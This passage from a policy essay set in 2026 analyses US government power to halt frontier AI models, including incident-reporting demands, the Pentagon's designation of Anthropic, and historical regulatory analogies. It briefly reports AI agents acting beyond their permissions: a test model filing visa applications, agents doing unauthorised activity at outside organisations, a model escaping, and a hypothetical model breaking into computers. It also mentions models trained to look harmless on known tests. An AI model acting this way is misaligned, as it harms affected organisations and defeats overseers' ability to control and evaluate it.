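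OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo's team of six will work at OpenAI for four months, but it cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's earlier promise. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the accord and did not mention that promise. Government involvement may therefore have weakened the commitment here by giving OpenAI an easier standard to meet.

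Fear of investigators does not obviously explain the pledges either. An evaluator with wide access might write a report that the FTC could use against the company, but a favorable report would help the company show that it had taken reasonable care. Anthropic limited the legal risk by withholding privileged information, such as confidential legal advice, from METR.

### The demand for incident reports

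The Super Intelligence Force applied more direct pressure in October. A test model at Anthropic had submitted one visa application through a public State Department form in May and 19 more in August. Anthropic reported the applications to the department, which had processed none of them. The task force then told all AI companies to report and correct such incidents. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over developers.

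The task force's leaders warned they would not tolerate "delayed notification", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. They described reporting as a national security duty, not a voluntary step. But UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* mentions no way of checking compliance and no penalty for failing to report. At a meeting on 15 October, the task force adopted its charter, which gave it 120 days to decide how the government should handle AI. It discussed no new laws or rules there, and Emil Michael, one of its vice chairs, still had to build the reporting system. Two days later, Clayton said the task force was considering making reports mandatory. He also said it had told Anthropic to help the affected organisations patch their systems, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

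Some disclosures followed the task force's demand, but the demand may not have caused them. Anthropic published a report confirming several incidents and told the task force that the activity had stopped. By 23 October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, as part of a review under way since the July breach. Anthropic had told the State Department about the visa applications before the demand.

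A fairer test would measure how long companies take to notify the people affected, before and after October. It would have to count from the day staff discovered each incident, because an investigation can uncover a hack months after it happened. If the typical delay fell from two months to a week at several companies, and stayed there after public interest faded, much of the improvement would be due to the demand.

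### How much to attribute to government power

Government power was probably a secondary cause of OpenAI's training pauses. The July breach and the September escape explain when OpenAI stopped, which work it stopped and what it repaired before restarting. No known official threat explains all three, though fear of prosecutors or the FTC may have made the company act faster. The reason OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra is less certain, because its researchers were worried and officials had recently interfered with a release.

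Anthropic's delay seems more likely to have been a decision by leaders who were worried about the next model and wanted a law to slow their competitors too. Government pressure more plausibly influenced what companies disclosed, but they had started disclosing before officials demanded it.

The companies' records could change this assessment. OpenAI's board minutes from July to September would show whether directors discussed a possible government order before they approved each pause. Its correspondence with Commerce, the White House and the FTC would show whether anyone had asked it to stop, and when it first learned of the investigation. The written conditions for restarting training would be especially useful, because they would show whether OpenAI was waiting for officials' approval or only for its engineers to finish the repairs. Anthropic's minutes should show when the company decided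 to delay pretraining, and drafts of its share prospectus might show whether it expected new legislation. The FTC has already subpoenaed both companies for documents about their incidents and safeguards, so it may see some of this evidence long before the public does.

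## When the influence fails

A halt power changes a profit-seeking firm's conduct in advance only if all five premises hold. Several of them have failed, sometimes for decades, in older industries with far more experience of regulation than AI.

### A ban that nobody expected again

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ban a chemical that posed an unreasonable risk, but only if a ban was the "least burdensome" way to address that risk. The EPA spent about ten years building a case against asbestos, which causes cancer and lung disease, and in 1989 issued a rule to phase out almost all asbestos products. Manufacturers sued, and in October 1991 a federal appeals court set most of the rule aside in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. The judges thought the agency had not properly compared a ban with milder measures.

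The EPA could not ban asbestos even though its dangers were well documented, so chemical companies had little reason to fear a ban on anything else. For the next 25 years, the agency did not complete another ban under that section on a chemical already in use. Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement in 2016, and the EPA banned the one type of asbestos still in use in 2024.

The same act worked better for new chemicals than for existing ones. A company had to notify the EPA before making a new chemical, and the agency could restrict it on less evidence. By 2005, according to Congress's auditors, these reviews had led to some action on more than 3,500 of about 32,000 new chemicals, including some that companies withdrew voluntarily. Companies therefore gave ground mainly on new chemicals, because the EPA had a credible power to restrict those but little real power over existing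 ones.

An agency with weak powers can still get agreements. In 2006 eight companies, including DuPont and 3M, promised the EPA they would cut emissions of PFOA, a long-lasting chemical used to make non-stick coatings, by 95% within four years. But some of them also faced lawsuits over PFOA, so the EPA may have had little influence on the promise.

For frontier AI, the main reason to doubt the threat is political. The Trump administration has prioritized competition with China and rejected a broad slowdown. According to BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*, the president has called some warnings about the technology a "hoax" and a "scam", and Michael would rather enforce existing law after something goes wrong than regulate in advance. A developer could reasonably conclude that officials would not hold back a leading American model for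 long.

The best evidence that the government would halt a frontier model is that the administration took two of Anthropic's models offline in June. But it let them return within 18 days, and other American models were available in the meantime. A short halt to one company's product is a much more credible threat than a long or industry-wide one. A developer that fears only a short interruption has a reason to fix jailbreaks quickly but little reason to make demanding safety commitments.

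### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In March 2026, officials designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, penalising it for keeping limits that it regarded as safety measures. This reversed the contingency premise. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the undisputed facts.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its AI model, Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate AI's surveillance capabilities. The Pentagon had accepted both limits when it gave Anthropic top-secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

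On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, which implied it was a danger to national security, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits, which implied it was essential. Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February, and the next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, even on work unrelated to defence. The formal supply-chain risk designation followed on 3 March.

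The government argues that armed forces cannot plan around software that might refuse an order. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses of a critical system. Most of the judges who heard Anthropic's appeal in Washington accepted a version of this argument. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that they cited tasks Claude had refused to do for government users and a dispute over its use in an overseas military operation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably worried that a defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage".

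Two courts reached opposite results, partly because the Pentagon relied on two statutes. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* compares the statutes' wording, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains the appeals court's reasoning.

| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
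| Statute | Section 3252 of the defence procurement code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Did Anthropic fit? | No; it could not reach or alter Claude once the Pentagon had it | Yes; training restrictions into a model was manipulation, even without bad intent |
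| Free speech | Officials retaliated against public criticism | Officials acted because contract talks had failed |
| Fair procedure | Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first | Prompt notice was enough, given the urgency |
| Result | Designation and wider bans unlawful | Exclusion from Pentagon systems and contract work stands |

The government's fear looks less justified in the California record than the result in Washington suggests. Government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model of its kind. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Emil Michael emailed Dario Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Michael had written the four-page memo justifying the designation, which argued in part that Anthropic had become "increasingly hostile" in the press.

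On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks this one will probably succeed, because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

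The appeals court's reading of "manipulate" matters beyond this contract. If training a model to refuse certain tasks can count as manipulation, a developer that sells to the Pentagon takes a legal risk whenever it adds a safeguard officials may dislike. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in her dissent that a contractor would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, the government could also use the act against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs.

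The California judge, Rita Lin, agreed that the Pentagon, like any customer, may choose its suppliers, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another company. But other developers learned from the dispute that refusing a demand could cost them business with the rest of the government and its contractors. If the Pentagon had simply ended the contract, they would have learned only that it was a demanding customer.

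### Cooperation as the standard

The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reports that in October Michael promised to use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that did not cooperate with the government. Stan (2026), in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, reports that Michael cited the June order as proof. Michael said that Anthropic refused to pull back a jailbroken model and was under controls within two hours, but people at Anthropic dispute his account.

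In that example, cooperating also served safety because it meant addressing a security weakness. But in February, the same official had been pressing the same company to remove restrictions. A developer that wants to avoid trouble therefore learns to do what officials ask, whether or not that makes its models safer.

Developers could have learned what to expect from the framework that officials finished in August, but the White House had still not published it by mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic things that outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covered, who had access to the text and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The framework is formally voluntary, but Mondaq's *License To Model* describes it as backed by the threat of immediate export controls. Officials may have helped participating companies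 prepare by explaining the criteria privately, but newcomers still cannot prepare.

Suppose a sanction would cost a developer $500 million. Better safeguards would lower the chance of the sanction by only one percentage point, because officials barely consider them. Accepting officials' contract terms and keeping quiet about policy would lower it by eight points. The safeguards are therefore worth $5 million to the developer, and the political compliance is worth $40 million. If officials doubled the sanction, those figures would rise to $10 million and $80 million, so the bigger threat would mostly lead to more political compliance.

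Real companies do not always follow this arithmetic. Anthropic kept its two limits, although it told the appeals court it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon hours after the break with Anthropic. How much OpenAI conceded is disputed. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed in an internal memo as "safety theater".

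### When paying is cheaper than complying

For decades, carmakers in the United States could pay a fine instead of meeting fuel economy standards. For much of that time, the fine was $5.50 per car for every tenth of a mile per gallon that a company's fleet fell short. A company that missed the standard by five miles per gallon owed $275 per car, less than half a percent of the price of a $60,000 car. Several European luxury brands paid regularly. Carmakers fought the regulator's move to raise the fine to $14, which suggests they expected the increase to matter. In 2025, Congress cut the fine to zero.

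A long pause in AI development could cost much more than the sanction it is meant to avoid. Suppose each week of a pause costs a developer $25 million, and promising to pause would remove a 10% risk of a halt costing $500 million. The promise is worth $50 million, so the developer would agree to pause for up to two weeks. A six-month pause would cost $650 million, more than the halt itself, so a developer that cared only about money would refuse even if a halt were otherwise certain. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation equals the cost of about seven hours of pausing.

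Officials could threaten a longer halt, but developers would be less likely to believe the threat because carrying it out would do more harm to customers and to the American position against China. Making the sanction severe enough to influence developers can therefore make it less credible.

A defender could reply that a halt might drive business customers away for good and cost billions, far more than a six-month pause would. But customers may also leave during a voluntary pause, especially if rivals keep improving their models. A rule requiring every developer to pause would reduce that loss, but it would have to come from Congress or an international agreement, not from a threat against one company.

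### What Boeing's reviewers did not know

No aircraft manufacturer doubts that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can keep aircraft from flying. Airlines cannot fly passengers on a new type of airliner until the FAA certifies it, and the agency can ground a whole fleet. Boeing still built the 737 MAX with a dangerous flaw, and two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

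The FAA lets Boeing employees do much of the checking on its behalf. The 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down automatically. During development, Boeing made the software about four times as powerful so that it would also work at low speeds, but some of the FAA officials who most needed to know about the change were unaware of it. The FAA agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In both 737 MAX crashes, false readings from a single sensor triggered the software. In a 2016 survey later obtained by congressional investigators, 39% of the Boeing employees who did checks for the FAA said they had perceived undue pressure.

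The grounding that followed lasted 20 months in the United States and cost Boeing billions of dollars. A company with full information about its aircraft would have fixed the software in advance, for far less money. The threat of grounding failed because the FAA did not understand the change and Boeing's decision-makers did not treat it as dangerous.

Delegation has a reasonable defence. Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than the FAA's, and airliners had become very safe during decades of delegated checks. In 2019 the FAA's acting head estimated that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees to do all the work itself. Congress kept the system in 2020 but required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical software and gave the FAA more control over who does the checks.

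Government testers of AI have the same problem with later changes. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes that after the main training run, developers can alter what a model can do with further training that uses too little computing power to cross a compute-based threshold. She adds that some important capabilities now come from several models working together, so a test of one model may miss them.

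A review before release also comes too late for anything a model does inside the company. A developer can use a new model to write code and run experiments for months before any customer sees it. The OpenAI model that reached the internet in September 2026 was a research model, and a reviewer waiting for the finished product would have had no reason to examine it. Outside evaluators such as METR's team at Anthropic can see more of this work, but METR cannot order a halt. California requires summaries, written by the developers, of some internal risks.

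### Encryption, open models and moving abroad

Michael defended export controls on AI by citing earlier American limits on encryption, which are an awkward precedent. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, so companies such as Netscape sold weaker versions of their software abroad. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. That year the American company RSA Data Security began selling strong encryption through an Australian subsidiary, using software developed there. The US government relaxed its rules in 2000.

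The controls still had some effect while they lasted, because many people abroad used American browsers with weak encryption. A control can therefore change what most customers use even if determined ones can avoid it. The same is probably true of AI. A frontier developer would find it harder than RSA did to move its work abroad, because it needs enormous data centres and advanced chips, and the US government controls the export of those chips.

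Publishing a model's weights is a quicker way to avoid government controls, and some developers do it anyway to attract users. The January 2025 control on weights covered only closed models, so a developer could have avoided it by publishing them.

American orders often can't reach foreign developers, whose models give customers an alternative. Mondaq warns companies outside the United States that they could lose American AI tools their business depends on. Those companies have a reason to switch suppliers before that happens. If many of them do, American developers will have more to lose from another halt, but officials will also have more reason not to order one.

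Controls on foreign staff could also push research abroad. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, says in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Biden administration generally exempted emerging technologies from the deemed-export rule because of the rule's effect on business in the United States. The June letter contained no such exemption, and Anthropic's foreign employees needed separate permission to use the models again.

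### Paper compliance and unreported incidents

Firms can respond to a threat by producing documents. After the ruling in Washington, federal contractors may have to find out where they use Anthropic's products, even indirectly, and report it to the government. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advises them to review their contracts and centralise their dealings with officials on the subject. This could take a lot of work, but it wouldn't make Claude safer.

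A secret review could also produce a misleading label. De Mooy suggests the government could encourage companies to take part by letting them say a model has completed the government's security review. If the criteria remain secret, customers will not know what the label means, and a developer will get the same advertising benefit from an easy review as from a hard one.

A threat can also make companies less willing to admit accidents. Stan reports that in October the Super Intelligence Force warned it would not tolerate a "failure to take responsibility". Suppose a developer discovers that its model has broken into another company's computers. If reporting the incident carries a 6% chance of a halt costing $500 million, the expected cost is $30 million. If the developer stays silent, there is a 10% chance that officials find out, and a 40% chance that they then order a halt. The combined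 chance of a halt is 4%, for an expected cost of $20 million, so silence is cheaper. Reporting would be cheaper only if the chance of discovery were above 15%.

Officials can make developers more likely to report incidents by improving their own chances of discovering them, for example by protecting whistleblowers. They can also reduce the penalties for developers that report honestly. American aviation regulators have done this since the 1970s. A pilot who accidentally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA can generally avoid a fine or suspension, with exceptions for crimes and accidents. A similar promise to AI developers would have to exclude repeated faults, or companies could keep avoiding penalties by reporting problems they had not fixed.

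### Free speech and the rule of law

Groups that rarely agree supported Anthropic in the Pentagon dispute. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) supported the company on behalf of civil liberties groups, the libertarian Cato Institute and a technology industry group. In the Washington case, 149 former judges, a group of retired senior officers and some OpenAI and Google employees also filed briefs supporting Anthropic.

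Their concern applies to halt powers generally. The Cato Institute argues that developing and using AI often involves speech protected by the First Amendment, and that a president could call a model dangerous in order to punish a company for being "too woke". It sees Michael's October threat as a possible case of jawboning, in which officials use threats to get what they could not openly require. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may not coerce private companies in order to punish or suppress speech.

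A company can challenge such a decision in court, contrary to what Cato says. Anthropic challenged the designation and won in California, and it saw some of the government's internal documents only after it sued. But a company may decide that a lawsuit is not worth the trouble, as Anthropic apparently did with the June order. The appeals court's ruling also makes retaliation harder to prove when a company has both criticised officials and refused their terms.

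This affects safety as well as liberty. Much of what the public knows about dangerous models comes from the companies that build them. Amodei had publicly warned about AI in surveillance and autonomous weapons, and in his memo Michael counted Anthropic's dealings with the press against the company. A developer that expects similar treatment has a reason to publish less about what its models can do wrong.

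### Public standards and secret tests

De Mooy accepts that governments should review some frontier models before release. She wants officials to publish the capabilities that trigger a review, set a deadline after which the developer may release the model, give written reasons for any restriction, and allow an appeal to another authority. To restrict a model past that deadline, officials would have to name the legal power they are using.

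Publishing a threshold would be of limited help, because developers would learn whether officials will review a model but not how to pass the review. To make their decisions depend on developers' safety conduct, officials would also have to say which safeguards count. For example, they could announce that a model above the threshold may go on sale if testers fail to bypass its cyber safeguards within a set number of hours.

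A deadline protects developers from endless delay, but its value to the public depends on whether testers can finish in time. If they need 40 days and the limit is 30, they will either let through a model they have not finished examining or restrict it as a precaution. A government that sets a short deadline therefore has to pay for enough testers, which the United States has not done so far.

A government can give written reasons even when national security is involved. In 2014 the appeals court in Washington ruled that Ralls, a Chinese-owned company that the president had ordered to sell its American wind farms, was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. An AI developer could have the same right.

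An appeal helps only if it is decided quickly. After the designation, Anthropic waited almost six months for the California judgment and nearly seven for the Washington one, while the June controls lasted 18 days. Most companies facing a wait of six or seven months would settle long before a court ruled. The fast hearing proposed in the FRONTIER Act would be more useful to them.

Procedural rules would not give officials any option between a request and a shutdown. Rasser (2026) argues for such options in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. One might be an order to fix a particular jailbreak within three days or switch off the affected feature. Developers would find that more credible than a threat to shut down a whole model, and it would be tied to a fault they could correct.

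Officials have good reasons to keep their exact cyber tests secret. If they published them, a developer could train a model to look harmless on them, and foreign governments could learn what American agencies can detect. De Mooy replies that for decades export rules stated the key lengths of controlled encryption while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified. The comparison is imperfect, because hacking skill, unlike key length, isn't a single number. But even a rough public description would let developers prepare.

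Some uncertainty about enforcement can make a rule more effective. Drivers who do not know where the speed cameras are have a reason to obey the posted limit everywhere. But if the limit is secret, they can only guess it or try to stay on good terms with the police. By that reasoning, officials should publish the safety standard and keep the test questions secret.

No standard exists for dangers nobody has thought of, so officials need some discretion to deal with them. In an emergency, they may have to act before they can explain why. A temporary order could allow this if it expired within days unless officials gave their reasons and said what the developer had to fix.
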